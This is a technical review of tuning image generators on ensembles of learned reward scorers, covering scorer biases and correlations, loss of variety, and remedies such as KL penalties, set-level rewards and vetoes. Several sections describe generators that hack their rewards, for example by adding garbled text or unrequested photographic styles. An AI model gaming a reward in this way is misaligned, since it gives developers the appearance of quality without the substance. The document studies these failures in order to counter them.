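| Tuned on | PickScore | HPSv2 | ImageReward | CLIPScore | Aesthetic | GenEval |
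|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore | +0.685 | 0.000 | +0.151 | −0.008 | +0.369 | −0.03 |
| HPSv2 | −0.034 | +0.005 | +0.110 | +0.003 | +0.035 | 0.00 |
| ImageReward | −0.012 | +0.002 | +0.101 | 0.000 | +0.014 | +0.01 |

Tuning on PickScore raised ImageReward by more than tuning on ImageReward did, but tuning on ImageReward did not raise PickScore. Because the effect depends on which scorer is used for tuning, a single correlation between the two can't describe it. GenEval fell only after tuning on PickScore, mostly because the share of images with correct colours dropped from 0.80 to 0.74. Similarly, when Hong and colleagues tuned Janus-Pro on HPS, its object-detector score fell.

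Two scorers with the same backbone can even have opposite biases. In *Follow-Your-Preference*, Shen, Yuan and colleagues (2025) studied inpainting, in which a generator fills in an erased part of a picture. They made 16 candidates for each prompt, used one scorer to pick the best and the worst, and trained on those pairs with DPO. They repeated this for nine scorers and two generators. HPSv2 favoured bright light, rich detail and vivid colour, while PickScore favoured dim light, simple compositions and muted colour.

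Whether a scorer's bias did harm depended on the generator. Tuning BrushNet on HPSv2 made its already vivid pictures garish. Tuning it on PickScore lowered its HPSv2 score from 27.51 to 27.32 but raised GPT-4's rating of the results from 79.4 to 82.7. FLUX.1 Fill produced plainer pictures, and tuning it on HPSv2 gave a higher GPT-4 rating than tuning it on PickScore, 84.7 against 84.2.

The agreement between HPSv2 and PickScore also changes with the generator. When the nine tuned versions of each generator are ranked by average score on BrushBench, one of the study's two test sets, the rank correlation between the two scorers is −0.37 for BrushNet and 0.84 for FLUX.1 Fill. The negative value comes from the two BrushNet versions tuned on these scorers; without them it is 0.14. HPSv2 and HPSv3, which have different backbones but come from the same family, have correlations of 0.90 for BrushNet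 and 0.83 for FLUX.1 Fill. These correlations compare averages over whole models, so they can't go into the effective-number formula, but they suggest that a correlation measured on one generator's images may not hold for another's.

Scorers that check rules can also conflict because the generator often drops one requirement when it gets another right. Wi, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Correlation-Weighted Multi-Reward Optimization for Compositional Generation*, split each prompt into separate requirements, such as an object, a colour or a count, and scored each one on ten images per prompt. Some pairs of scores were negatively correlated, and the share of such pairs grew as prompts became more complex. Because these correlations come from the generator, they are weak evidence about the scorers' errors.

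Wi and colleagues use the correlations to set weights. Score k gets a weight proportional to exp(1 − α_k), where α_k is its average correlation with the other scores, so a score that duplicates the others counts for less. For three preference scorers with mutual correlations of 0.45 and an unrelated OCR check, the rule would give the OCR check a weight of 0.31 and each preference scorer 0.23, a small change from equal weights of 0.25.

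The scorers may not stay independent under heavy tuning. When Shen and colleagues trained on more candidates and more pairs chosen by HPSv2, the scores from HPSv2, ImageReward, the aesthetic predictor and even PickScore, whose bias is opposite to HPSv2's, all improved. GPT-4's rating fell markedly in the later stages, though that rating is also a model's judgement.

Shen and colleagues' ensemble, which ranks candidates by their average rank across the scorers, did better than HPSv2 or PickScore alone. The follow-up, *Follow-Your-Preference++* (Yuan, Shen and colleagues, 2026), reports that the ensemble still suffered from reward hacking and traces the scorers' biases to differences in their training data. The revised version calibrates the scorers against one another before combining them.

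## Do generators tuned on several scorers keep their variety?

An ensemble of scorers could cancel out all its members' individual errors and still leave a generator that draws nearly the same picture every time, because a generator can lose variety even when the scores contain no errors. Whether using several scorers preserves variety depends on how strong the tuning is and whether the scorers give their highest scores to different images.

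### Maximising any score leads to a single image

Jena and colleagues prove that a generator tuned only to raise its average score should end up making one image per prompt. Let p(x) be the probability of image x and r(x) its score. The probabilities must add up to one, and the proof enforces this with a constant c (a Lagrange multiplier). The quantity to maximise becomes

Σ p(x) ( r(x) − c ) + c

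If any image scored above c, giving it more probability would raise the total without limit, so c must be at least as high as the best score. Giving probability to an image that scores below c lowers the total, so that image should get none. If c were above the best score, no image would get any probability, and the probabilities couldn't add up to one. So c equals the best score, and all the probability goes to the image with that score.

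The proof does not depend on the scorer's accuracy or the tuning method. A real generator may be unable to reach that endpoint, but Jena and colleagues saw a substantial loss of variety even when they trained only a small adapter.

Ties are an exception, because any split of probability between images that share the top score is equally good. Jena and colleagues assume that the score has no plateau at its maximum. That assumption suits PickScore, which rarely gives two images the same score, but not GenEval, which gives 1 to every image with the right objects. A generator tuned on GenEval alone could reach the maximum with all its variety intact or by producing a single picture. Adding PickScore to GenEval would break the ties and leave a single best image, so a sum of scores can have a narrower optimum than one of the scores alone.

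The argument also explains a failed remedy. Clark and colleagues, who developed DRaFT, had tried switching off a random part of the scorer during tuning, in some runs more than 95% of it, and the generator still collapsed. Jena and colleagues point out that the generator was then maximising the average over all the random choices u:

r̃(x) = average over u of r_u(x)

The average reward r̃(x) is a fixed function with its own best image, so the randomness only replaced one reward with another. Each random choice also gives a slightly different scorer, so r̃(x) is the mean of a very large ensemble, but these scorers share their parameters and probably give high scores to similar images.

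The same reasoning applies to ensembles of separate scorers. A weighted sum, a minimum and a mean minus a variance penalty each combine the scores for image x into one number, which doesn't depend on what else the generator makes. Without a KL penalty, the generator therefore maximises its reward by producing only the image with the highest combined score. Changing the rule can change which image that is. In the earlier example with three images, the garish one scored highest under the mean and the glossy one scored highest under the other rules, but making both was never the best strategy under any rule.

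Majority voting and Pareto selection compare images with one another, so the proof doesn't cover them directly. But if one image beats every other by majority vote, it is the preferred image in every training pair that contains it. Pareto selection keeps several images from each batch that make different trade-offs between the scorers, but Parrot then gives those with higher total scores more weight in training.

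### What several scorers can preserve under a KL penalty

A KL penalty stops the generator short of a single image, because the exact solution only reweights the base model's images by exp(score/β). Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *DiverseGRPO*, describe how variety disappears without one. They divide a generator's images for a prompt into modes, such as different compositions or lighting. If w_k is the share of images in mode k and r_k is that mode's average score, then

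dw_k/dt = w_k ( r_k − average score over all modes )

where t measures the amount of training. Modes that score above the average grow and the rest shrink. The solution is

w_k(t) = w_k(0) · exp( r_k t ) / Z

which is the KL-penalised solution with t in place of 1/β. In this simplified model, training for longer without a penalty has the same effect as lowering β. A generator that still looks varied may therefore simply not have trained for long enough to collapse.

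Suppose the base model draws a prompt equally often as a photograph, a painting, a cartoon or a sketch. One scorer scores photographs 1 and the other styles 0. With β = 0.2, a photograph's weight is exp(1/0.2) = exp(5), or about 148, against 1 for each of the others, so 98% of the tuned model's images are photographs.

The table shows two options for the second scorer. The "painting" scorer gives the four looks scores of 0, 1, 0 and 0, and the "similar" scorer gives them 0.9, 0.1, 0 and 0. The last column shows the Vendi score calculated from the shares, treating the four looks as completely different from one another.

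| Reward, with β = 0.2 | Photograph | Painting | Cartoon | Sketch | Effective number of looks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 4.0 |
| One scorer | 98.0% | 0.7% | 0.7% | 0.7% | 1.1 |
| Mean with the painting scorer | 46.2% | 46.2% | 3.8% | 3.8% | 2.6 |
| Mean − 0.5 × variance, painting scorer | 43.4% | 43.4% | 6.6% | 6.6% | 3.0 |
| Minimum with the painting scorer | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 4.0 |
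| Mean with the similar scorer | 97.2% | 1.1% | 0.8% | 0.8% | 1.2 |
| Minimum with the similar scorer | 96.8% | 1.1% | 1.1% | 1.1% | 1.2 |

Averaging two scorers that rate different looks highest preserves both looks, while adding a scorer with nearly the same ratings changes almost nothing. Part of the benefit of averaging differing scorers comes from weaker tuning, because the highest value falls from 1 to 0.5. Tuning on the original scorer alone with β = 0.4 would leave photographs at 80% and the effective number of looks at 2.0. If the developer instead doubled the mean so that its highest value was 1 again, photographs and paintings would each get 49.7%, and cartoons and sketches would almost vanish. Paintings therefore remain because the scorers' ratings differ, but cartoons and sketches remain only because the reward is weak.

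The balance between photographs and paintings is also sensitive to small changes in the weights. With weights of 0.52 and 0.48 instead of 0.5 each, the shares at β = 0.2 are 51% and 42%. At β = 0.01, where tuning is stronger, the same weights give photographs 98%. Combining scorers that rate different styles highest therefore slows the collapse but doesn't prevent it under strong tuning.

The minimum keeps all four looks here because no look satisfies both scorers, so tuning doesn't push the generator toward any of them. But the minimum can also remove a look that the mean would keep. For example, if both scorers give the photograph, painting and cartoon 0, but one gives the sketch 1 and the other gives it −1, the mean leaves the sketch at 25% and the minimum cuts it to 0.2%.

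The popular scorers fall between the painting scorer and the similar one, depending on the feature. Most of them give attractive faces higher scores, so an ensemble would probably narrow the range of faces almost as much as one scorer does. HPSv2 and PickScore pushed brightness and colour in opposite directions in the inpainting experiments, so averaging them might preserve more variety in lighting.

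### Variety within a prompt and a common style across prompts

The four looks can disappear in two ways. If the scorers prefer photographs for every prompt, the tuned generator makes only photographs. If they prefer paintings for landscapes and cartoons for animals, each prompt ends up with one look, but looks still vary across prompts.

The average distance between images generated from the same prompt falls equally in both cases. Liu and colleagues (in *Beyond the Dirac Delta*), Sorokin and colleagues, and He, Ye and colleagues (2025, in *GARDO*) all use this kind of measure, which can miss a style that the images share.

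Other measures pool images from many prompts. The total spread of such a pool is the average spread within prompts plus the spread between the prompts' average images. Jena and colleagues generate 50 images for each of 40 prompts, so their spectral distance reflects both kinds of spread. Sorokin and colleagues compute their spectral distance against 10,000 samples from COCO, a collection of captioned photographs, so it probably reflects mainly the spread between prompts.

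Spectral distance compares only spread, so it does not detect a glossy look that tuning adds equally to every image. FID detects such a shift because its formula includes the distance between the two sets' averages, but it rises just as much when people wanted the new style.

| Measure | Less variety within one prompt | One style across prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between same-prompt images (DINO, DreamSim or CLIP features) | catches it | misses it, unless each prompt's images also become more alike |
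| Vendi score over several prompts | catches it in part | catches it in part |
| Spectral distance, many images per prompt | catches it in part | catches a narrower range of styles, but not a shift that all images share |
| Spectral distance, few images per prompt | mostly misses it | same as above |
| FID, few images per prompt | mostly misses it | reacts to it, but also to a welcome change of style |
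| Generalised recall | catches it in part | reacts to it, but also to a welcome change of style |
| CLIPScore | misses it | catches it only where the prompt asked for another style |

In Jena and colleagues' experiments, tuning on PickScore or HPSv2 made pictures more cartoonish, even when the prompt asked for a photo. The tuned generators also consistently scored below the base models on CLIPScore, which helped to reveal this common style although it doesn't measure variety. A generator that draws cartoons when people ask for photographs has lost variety across prompts, even if the cartoons differ greatly from one another.

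### Measurements after tuning on one scorer

Jena and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 and Stable Diffusion XL with DRaFT, each once on PickScore and once on HPSv2, which gave four generators tuned without a KL penalty. They then tried three ways of keeping variety: a KL penalty at eight strengths from 0.1 to 50, shrinking the adapter's changes to the weights, and their own method, AIG. AIG blends the predictions of the base and tuned models at each denoising step, moving from only the base model at the start to only the tuned one at the end. The layout therefore comes mostly from the base model and the finish mostly from the tuned one.

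Jena and colleagues plot the scores against recall, FID and spectral distance. AIG gave the best trade-off on both generators and both scorers, though its lead was smaller after tuning on HPSv2. Shrinking the adapter tended to beat the KL penalty for PickScore, but the KL penalty tended to do better for HPSv2. In a user study with 36 participants and more than 1,500 votes, people preferred AIG's images to those of the unpenalised generators for both variety and quality.

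AIG relies on each kind of picture that the base model makes having a high-scoring version close to it. Jena and colleagues expect this to hold for changes in style, but less reliably for changes in the number or position of objects.

Liu and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on the same two scorers, again separately. Each table cell gives the DreamSim distance between images generated from the same prompt, followed by the trained score from 0 to 1. GRPO is the group method that Flow-GRPO introduced for flow models, and DRIFT is Liu and colleagues' own method.

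| Generator and scorer | Base model | GRPO | GRPO with KL penalty | DRIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD 1.5, PickScore | 0.748 / 0.27 | 0.380 / 0.59 | 0.415 / 0.55 | 0.570 / 0.92 |
| SD 1.5, HPSv2 | 0.748 / 0.30 | 0.425 / 0.54 | 0.434 / 0.60 | 0.574 / 0.93 |
| SD 3.5 Medium, PickScore | 0.647 / 0.17 | 0.376 / 0.74 | 0.401 / 0.74 | 0.469 / 0.91 |
| SD 3.5 Medium, HPSv2 | 0.647 / 0.23 | 0.387 / 0.77 | 0.403 / 0.79 | 0.446 / 0.90 |

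GRPO without a penalty lost 40% to 49% of the base model's distance in all four cases, and the KL penalty recovered only 3% to 10% of the loss. The loss was similar for PickScore and HPSv2, even though they favour different lighting and colours in some settings. That fits the proof, in which variety disappears whatever the scorer prefers. The similar losses don't show whether the two scorers led to the same pictures, which matters for combining them.

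DRIFT makes three changes to GRPO. It generates twice as many images as it needs and trains on a group with similar scores, to leave out extreme ones. It adds noise to the prompt's representation, mostly in the early steps. It also rewards an image for differing from the others in its group.

DRIFT computes that bonus with DreamSim, so DreamSim distances favour it. For Stable Diffusion 1.5 tuned on PickScore, DRIFT beats GRPO with a KL penalty by 0.570 to 0.415 on DreamSim distance and by 0.143 to 0.110 on a CLIP-based distance. The two are nearly equal on generalised recall (0.297 to 0.295) and the Vendi score (44.9 to 43.7). But DRIFT reaches a much higher PickScore without losing more variety than the penalised generator.

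Sorokin and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Stable Diffusion XL with ReFL. The table compares ordinary ReFL with ImageReFL and with "combined generation", which uses the base model for the first 10 of 40 steps on Stable Diffusion 1.5 (20 on Stable Diffusion XL) and the tuned model for the rest. Higher DINO distances and lower spectral distances are better.

| Generator and scorer | Measure | ReFL | Combined generation | ImageReFL |
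|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD 1.5, HPSv2.1 | DINO distance | 0.172 | 0.220 | 0.220 |
| | Spectral | 0.0093 | 0.0066 | 0.0059 |
| | Log spectral | 0.164 | 0.123 | 0.129 |
| SD 1.5, PickScore | DINO distance | 0.179 | 0.219 | 0.217 |
| | Spectral | 0.0188 | 0.0107 | 0.0100 |
| | Log spectral | 0.083 | 0.071 | 0.068 |
| SD XL, HPSv2.1 | DINO distance | 0.153 | 0.232 | 0.212 |
| | Spectral | 0.0073 | 0.0052 | 0.0054 |
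| | Log spectral | 0.147 | 0.059 | 0.061 |
| SD XL, PickScore | DINO distance | 0.122 | 0.217 | 0.209 |
| | Spectral | 0.0179 | 0.0111 | 0.0092 |
| | Log spectral | 0.135 | 0.054 | 0.058 |

Leaving the early steps to the base model made same-prompt images more varied in every case and improved both spectral distances. Viewers also preferred ImageReFL to ordinary ReFL for variety in 68.5% to 77.3% of votes across the four settings. The table has no row for the base model, so it shows how much more variety these methods kept than ReFL but not how much they lost overall.

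Which scorer appears to harm variety more also depends on the spectral distance used. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, tuning on PickScore gave twice the plain spectral distance of tuning on HPSv2.1 but half the logarithmic distance, while the same-prompt distances were almost equal. The plain version depends mostly on the features that vary most between images, and the logarithmic version weighs relative changes in all features equally.

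Sorokin and colleagues also tested AIG, which had the highest DINO distance in three of the four settings but lower MPS and ImageReward scores than ordinary ReFL in all four. For Stable Diffusion XL tuned on HPSv2.1, for example, ImageReward was 1.295 with AIG and 1.475 with ordinary ReFL. AIG therefore preserved variety but reduced quality more than would be expected from Jena and colleagues' study.

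### When many images tie for the best score

He and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on GenEval and an OCR check instead of a taste scorer. The variety column gives the average cosine distance between images from the same prompt, measured with DINOv3 and multiplied by 100. In the upper part of the table, all the versions with a KL penalty were trained with GRPO.

| Trained score | Method | Trained score after tuning | Variety |
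|---|---|---|---|
| None | base model | 0.63 (GenEval), 0.58 (OCR) | 21.84 |
| OCR | GRPO, no penalty | 0.93 | 18.15 |
| OCR | GRPO, KL penalty, no division by the standard deviation | 0.86 | 21.32 |
| OCR | GARDO without its variety bonus | 0.91 | 19.89 |
| OCR | GARDO | 0.92 | 21.60 |
| GenEval | GRPO, no penalty | 0.95 | 15.60 |
| GenEval | GRPO, KL penalty, no division by the standard deviation | 0.81 | 21.73 |
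| GenEval | GARDO without its variety bonus | 0.95 | 19.98 |
| GenEval | GARDO | 0.95 | 24.95 |
| GenEval | DiffusionNFT, no penalty | 0.94 | 11.78 |
| GenEval | DiffusionNFT, KL penalty | 0.72 | 13.87 |
| GenEval | GARDO with DiffusionNFT | 0.95 | 14.57 |

A generator can maximise GenEval without losing variety among the images that pass, yet GRPO lost 29% of the base model's variety and DiffusionNFT lost 46%. The training process itself must narrow the output. A better combination of scorers wouldn't fix this, because the narrowing doesn't come from a preference in the reward.

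Dividing by the group's standard deviation magnifies small score differences. Without a penalty, dropping this step raised variety slightly, from 18.15 to 19.37 on OCR and from 15.60 to 15.91 on GenEval.

GARDO also uses several scorers, but in an unusual way. The generator trains on one score, and two others, the aesthetic predictor and ImageReward, help decide which images get a KL penalty. For each image, He and colleagues compute

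uncertainty = w(trained score) − average of w(aesthetic) and w(ImageReward)

where w is the share of the other images in the batch that this image outscores. An image that beats 95% of the batch on OCR but only 20% and 30% on the other two scorers has an uncertainty of 0.70. At first, GARDO penalises only the 10% of images with the highest uncertainty, and it adjusts that share during training. It also resets the reference model to the current generator at least every 100 steps.

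Without the variety bonus, this method kept more variety than unpenalised GRPO (19.98 against 15.60 on GenEval) at nearly the same trained score. This is some evidence that disagreement between scorers can help protect variety, but the run also added a KL penalty and reset the reference model, so it is unclear how much the scorers contributed. An ordinary KL penalty kept more variety (21.73), but its GenEval score was much lower.

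The full version of GARDO multiplies an image's advantage, when positive, by the image's distance from the nearest other image in its group. After GenEval tuning, this made the generator's images more varied than the base model's. But the distance and the variety measure both use DINOv3, so some of the increase may be specific to DINOv3.

### Tuning on several scores at once

Jena and colleagues, Liu and colleagues, and Sorokin and colleagues tuned each generator on a single scorer. He and colleagues ran one weighted sum, 0.8 × OCR + 0.1 × aesthetic score + 0.1 × ImageReward, without a KL penalty. The OCR score rose much more slowly than with GARDO, but they plotted only the rewards for this run and reported no variety figure. Parrot's user study had no question about variety.

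In *Multi-Axis Max@K Reinforcement Learning for Representative Diversity in Text-to-Image Generation*, Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026) tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on seven colour scores (red, green, blue, warm, cool, light neutral and dark neutral) and measured the variety of its images. A fixed rule divides each pixel among the seven colours, so an image's colour scores add up to one. To discourage ugly pictures, they multiplied each colour score by PickScore.

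One run scored each image separately, standardised the seven products of PickScore and a colour score within the group, and added them up. Without standardising, the sum would equal PickScore, because the colour scores add up to one. With standardising, the sum no longer equals PickScore exactly, but it still doesn't reward a group of images for having different colours.

The other run, which uses their method MultiMaxPO, changes the order of the calculation. For a set of images x_1 to x_k, it takes the best score in the set for each colour and then adds over the colours:

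G = Σ_d max_i r_d( x_i )

An image gets credit for a colour only if it scores higher on that colour than the other images in the set. Ten red pictures get hardly more credit in total than one, but adding a blue picture raises the total.

Onoda and colleagues measured variety in colour by generating 12 images for each held-out prompt, taking the highest score among them for each colour, and averaging over colours and prompts. Twelve identical images would score 0.143, and the base model scored 0.236. Tuning on the sum of seven scores for each image did not increase variety (0.227). MultiMaxPO, which rewards the whole set of images, scored 0.370, 57% above the base model.

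This study does not test an ensemble of taste scorers, because its colour scores compete by design, while PickScore, HPSv2 and ImageReward partly agree. It also has no run on PickScore alone to show how much variety tuning on one scorer would have removed. A direct answer would need the same generator tuned on one taste scorer and on several, with equal drift from the base model and the same variety measures, and none of these studies makes that comparison.

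Onoda and colleagues also show why rewarding a set works. Suppose each image belongs to exactly one of D categories, and category d has probability q_d. The expected number of categories that appear among k images is

Σ_d ( 1 − (1 − q_d)^k )

For k = 1, the sum equals 1 whatever the probabilities are, so scoring images one at a time can't encourage variety. For any larger k, the sum is highest when all categories are equally likely. In the example with four looks, a set of four images covers 2.73 looks on average if it comes from the base model and 1.08 if it comes from the generator that makes 98% photographs.

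The same method made the perceived race and gender of people in generated images more balanced. A fairness measure, which is 1 when all categories are equally common, rose by 0.22 to 0.36 on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and by 0.07 to 0.19 on the larger FLUX.1-dev. Measures of image quality and fit to the prompt held steady. The method needs a list of categories in advance, so it can't protect kinds of variety that the developer didn't think of.

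DiverseGRPO groups the images for a prompt by DreamSim distance and gives each image a bonus of √(N/n), where N is the number of images for the prompt and n is the number in its group. If 20 of 24 images look alike and the other four form a second group, each image in the larger group gets a bonus of 1.10 and each image in the smaller group gets 2.45. The method also constrains the early denoising steps more tightly, because Liu, Huang and colleagues found that the first third of the steps accounts for about 66% of the change in variety. They report 13% to 18% more variety than GRPO at the same quality.

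DRIFT's bonus also depends on the rest of the group. By Liu and colleagues' own derivation, the bonuses over all the denoising steps add up to a reward for how much the finished image differs from its group. This changes which images earn the most reward, which probably explains why DRIFT keeps more variety than a KL penalty alone. It also conflicts with their proof that the bonus leaves the optimal generator unchanged, since in that case the optimum without a KL penalty would still be a single image.

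## How should a set of scorers be chosen and tested?

A developer can't tell from a list of scorers which errors the whole set will miss, because some errors appear only during tuning. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* addressed this by adding rewards one at a time and recording what went wrong after each addition.

### Adding rewards one at a time

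They tuned FLUX.2-dev, a 32-billion-parameter image generator, with DiffusionNFT on 10,000 prompts from users of the Arena site. For each of 1,000 other prompts, Gemini 3.5 Flash, a vision-language model, compared the tuned generator's image with the untuned generator's. GPT-5.4 repeated the comparisons as a second judge.

The researchers began with a preference scorer, Arena's own in one set of runs and PickScore in another. When they tuned on either alone, the score kept rising while the images left out more and more of what users had requested, so they added a faithfulness reward. A language model turned each training prompt into about 18 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the image contains skulls and whether the skulls are tiny. A vision-language model answered them during training, and the reward was the share of "yes" answers.

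The faithfulness reward helped, but the generator now overdid the requested content. When a prompt described toys that appear only as shapes in the steam from a cup of tea, the generator also put a solid wooden horse on the table. The researchers then added a constraint reward, based on questions about whether the image was free of things nobody had requested. When they applied it to every prompt, the generator dropped harmless background detail and left plain white behind the subject. They then limited it to the prompts that leave little freedom, about 31% of them, which include "Top down pixel trader space ship with no background" but not "cat in red moccasins".

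Each reward was standardised separately, and the results were summed with equal weights. The table shows the percentage of comparisons that the tuned generator won against the untuned one. Two of the runs used neither preference scorer as a separate reward, so each has only one pair of results.

| Rewards | Arena scorer, Gemini | Arena scorer, GPT-5.4 | PickScore, Gemini | PickScore, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
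| DiffusionNFT's published mix of five scorers | 29.0 | 39.6 | | |
| Faithfulness only | 36.6 | 36.7 | | |
| Preference only | 50.7 | 41.7 | 46.1 | 51.7 |
| Preference and faithfulness | 58.9 | 55.7 | 57.7 | 53.7 |
| Same, with the constraint on every prompt | 60.5 | 55.6 | 52.0 | 49.9 |
| Same, with the constraint on strict prompts only (Stage 1) | 64.2 | 56.1 | 58.1 | 61.1 |
| Stage 1 with a veto on two hacks (Stage 2) | 63.5 | 56.7 | 57.1 | 58.5 |
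| Average of the Stage 1 and Stage 2 weights (Stage 3) | 66.0 | 57.2 | 62.6 | 62.3 |

With PickScore, adding the constraint to every prompt made the generator worse than having no constraint at all. Limiting it to strict prompts repaired the damage, but by Gemini's count it gained only 0.4 points over preference and faithfulness alone. (The paper's text claims 4.9 points, which doesn't match its table.)

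### The audit and the veto

The researchers then examined 205 cases in which the best Stage 1 generator failed, and found two recurring hacks. The generator added garbled text that nobody requested, for example on a napkin. It also produced cinematic photographs when users requested other styles, such as illustrations like those of the storybook artist Elsa Beskow.

They built a detector for each. The text detector inspects a single image. The photograph detector compares the image with one the untuned generator made for the same prompt, and applies only when the prompt names a non-photographic style. If either detector finds its hack, v is 1, and the standardised preference score z becomes

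z_safe = z − v · max( z, 0 )

so the image loses any positive preference score but keeps a negative one. Passing the detectors earns nothing. When the researchers instead added a fourth reward for passing, the win rate by Gemini's count dropped from 63.5% to 52.6% with the Arena scorer and from 57.1% to 41.9% with PickScore. Any reward the generator can collect becomes something else to exploit, while a veto only removes a gain.

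The veto has a gap that the researchers don't discuss. They standardise z over a batch of 48 prompts, so a positive z means an image scored above the batch average, not above the average for its own prompt. If every image for a difficult prompt scores below the batch average, one with garbled text can score highest among them and still have a negative z. The veto then does nothing, and training still favours that image over the others for the prompt. Standardising within each prompt would close this gap.

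Stage 2 did not beat Stage 1 overall, as Gemini's results for the two were within each other's margins of error. But the detectors changed what each generator was good at. A larger share of Stage 2's wins came from faithfulness (16% against 9%) and clean text (9% against 3%). Stage 1 clearly lost on 204 prompts and Stage 2 on 234, but only 92 prompts were in both groups. Averaging the two generators' weights gave the best result in every column. The averaged generator also did best on 791 prompts from an outside benchmark, with 60.1% against 56.3% for either parent. Averaging two saved versions of the Stage 2 generator did not bring the same gain, so the benefit seems to come from combining different rewards.

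Human voters agreed that the finished generator had improved. On Arena's public leaderboard, where people compare images without knowing which generator made them, FLUX.2-dev rose from 1,133 to 1,190 after Stage 1 and to 1,202 after Stage 3. That 69-point gain corresponds to winning about 60% of comparisons with the original. The 12-point difference between Stages 1 and 3 is within the margin of error of about 13, and Stage 2 never went on the leaderboard, so there is no human evidence about the veto by itself. The researchers trained each version once and picked the best of five checkpoints using the same 1,000 prompts on which they report results. They give no measurement of variety.

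Almost every reward in this study repaired one failure and exposed or caused another. Preference scores led to missing content, rewarding faithfulness led to clutter, and the constraint led to empty backgrounds. The pattern also depends on the generator. When the researchers moved to Ideogram 4, tuning damaged its ability to render text, so they added an OCR reward. They saw no clear hacks on that model that called for a veto.

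The number of scorers mattered much less than what they measured. DiffusionNFT's published mix uses PickScore, HPSv2 and CLIPScore throughout and adds GenEval and an OCR check in some stages. The generator tuned on this mix lost to the untuned one in 71% of Gemini's comparisons. The three scorers used throughout are all based on CLIP, and the two preference scorers were trained on images from generators much weaker than FLUX.2, which may explain why they made it worse.

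### Labelling pairs with one scorer or nine

The inpainting experiments of Shen, Yuan and colleagues allow a more direct comparison of one scorer with several. In their ensemble runs, they ranked the candidate images with all nine scorers, then used the one with the best average rank as the preferred image and the one with the worst as the rejected image. They had GPT-4 grade the results out of 100 on two benchmarks.

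| Source of the labels | BrushNet, BrushBench | BrushNet, EditBench | FLUX.1 Fill, BrushBench | FLUX.1 Fill, EditBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned generator | 79.4 | 57.0 | 83.9 | 67.0 |
| Random labels | 79.2 | 56.8 | 83.5 | 66.9 |
| HPSv2 | 79.9 | 57.7 | 84.7 | 68.2 |
| PickScore | 82.7 | 59.6 | 84.2 | 67.1 |
| Average rank over nine scorers | 82.2 | 59.0 | 84.6 | 67.5 |

The ensemble didn't come first in any column, and PickScore alone did just as well averaged over all four (73.4 against 73.3). The ensemble is still useful because it never did badly, and a developer wouldn't know beforehand which single scorer suits a generator. It beat both only when the researchers tuned the training settings and used more data.

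Averaging scorers with opposite biases did not cancel the biases either. GPT-4 also rated the pictures for brightness, composition and colour. On BrushNet, the ratings for the ensemble's pictures lay 74% to 82% of the way from PickScore's towards HPSv2's, and on FLUX.1 Fill they lay a little over halfway. An ensemble's preferences follow those of most of its members, and on BrushNet most of the nine evidently favoured bright, busy pictures like HPSv2's.

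To find the source of these tastes, Yuan and colleagues had GPT-4 rate 1,000 image pairs from each scorer's training data. In HPSv2's data, the preferred images scored higher than the rejected ones by 1.4 points for brightness, 3.6 for composition and 4.1 for colour. In PickScore's data, the gaps were between −0.2 and 0.2. These results explain HPSv2's taste, but PickScore's neutral data doesn't explain its preference for dim and muted pictures.

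Their attempts to improve the ensemble show how hard small differences are to interpret. Dropping VQAScore, a weak scorer of prompt fit, raised GPT-4's grade for FLUX.1 Fill from 87.6 to 89.0. Weighting each scorer by GPT-4's grade for the generator tuned on that scorer alone raised it to 89.2 instead. But for FLUX.1 Fill those grades differ by only 1% to 2%, so the weights were almost equal. If such a small change can add 1.6 points, ordinary variation between training runs may account for much of both gains.

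The calibrated version replaces each score with the share of the other candidates that the image beats, averages this over the scorers, and trains the generator to match the size of the gap within a pair, so a pair that the scorers barely separate has little effect. GPT-4's grade rose from 83.1 to 83.7 on BrushNet and from 87.6 to 88.5 on FLUX.1 Fill. However, Yuan and colleagues found that this method amplified the biases the scorers share. To offset them, they gave more weight to CLIPScore and the Perception Encoder, neither of which was trained on preference votes. Both were useful for this, although the earlier paper had judged them unreliable for evaluating generators.

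### Choosing the members

The developer can start by generating images with the untuned model, for instance 16 for each of 100 prompts, and scoring them with every candidate scorer. The next step is to compute the rank correlation between each pair of scorers within each prompt, so that score offsets between prompts don't matter, and average it over prompts. With 16 images per prompt, the standard error is about 0.26 for a single prompt's correlation and about 0.03 for the average over 100 prompts. If two scorers correlate at 0.8, the second adds little, by the effective-number formula, unless most of that agreement reflects real quality.

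Separating quality from shared error takes human judgements, though perhaps not many. Kao, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *AutoRubric-T2I*, needed only 256 human comparisons to choose among written criteria that a vision-language model applies to images. Their method carries over to scorers. Write z_k(a) − z_k(b) for the difference between scorer k's standardised scores for images a and b, and fit

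probability that people prefer a = σ( Σ_k w_k ( z_k(a) − z_k(b) ) )

with a penalty proportional to the sum of the |w_k|. The penalty sets the weights of weak and redundant members to zero. Kao and colleagues got better predictions when they kept only positive weights. The regression has a blind spot, because it sees only images from the untuned generator. A detector for garbled text would get a weight near zero if the untuned generator rarely produces any, even though tuning may make it common.

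Published accuracy figures are a poor substitute for such a test. HPSv3 matched people's preferences on 74.0% of pairs in the HPSv3 test set, but on only 59.4% in MMRB2, a benchmark outside the older scorers' training data. On MMRB2, PickScore matched them on 57.4% of pairs, HPSv2 on 54.6% and ImageReward on 53.0%. Guessing would give 50%.

Of the scorers that pass, the developer should keep ones with different backbones and different sources of human votes. At least one should measure something other than taste, such as whether the requested objects are present, and Yuan and colleagues' counterweights suggest including one that was never trained on votes. The developer should then standardise each score separately, preferably within each prompt, a step that brought most of the general gains in the MARBLE experiments.

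### Testing the tuned generator

Before tuning, the developer should set aside one scorer whose backbone and training votes differ from those of every scorer in the ensemble. This scorer should not influence the choice of weights, penalty strengths or checkpoints, because each choice it influences makes it less independent. For an ensemble of PickScore and HPSv2, ImageReward would be a reasonable choice. A training run on random labels, like the one in the inpainting study, is a useful control that takes little extra work, because it shows how far the scores move when the labels carry no information about quality.

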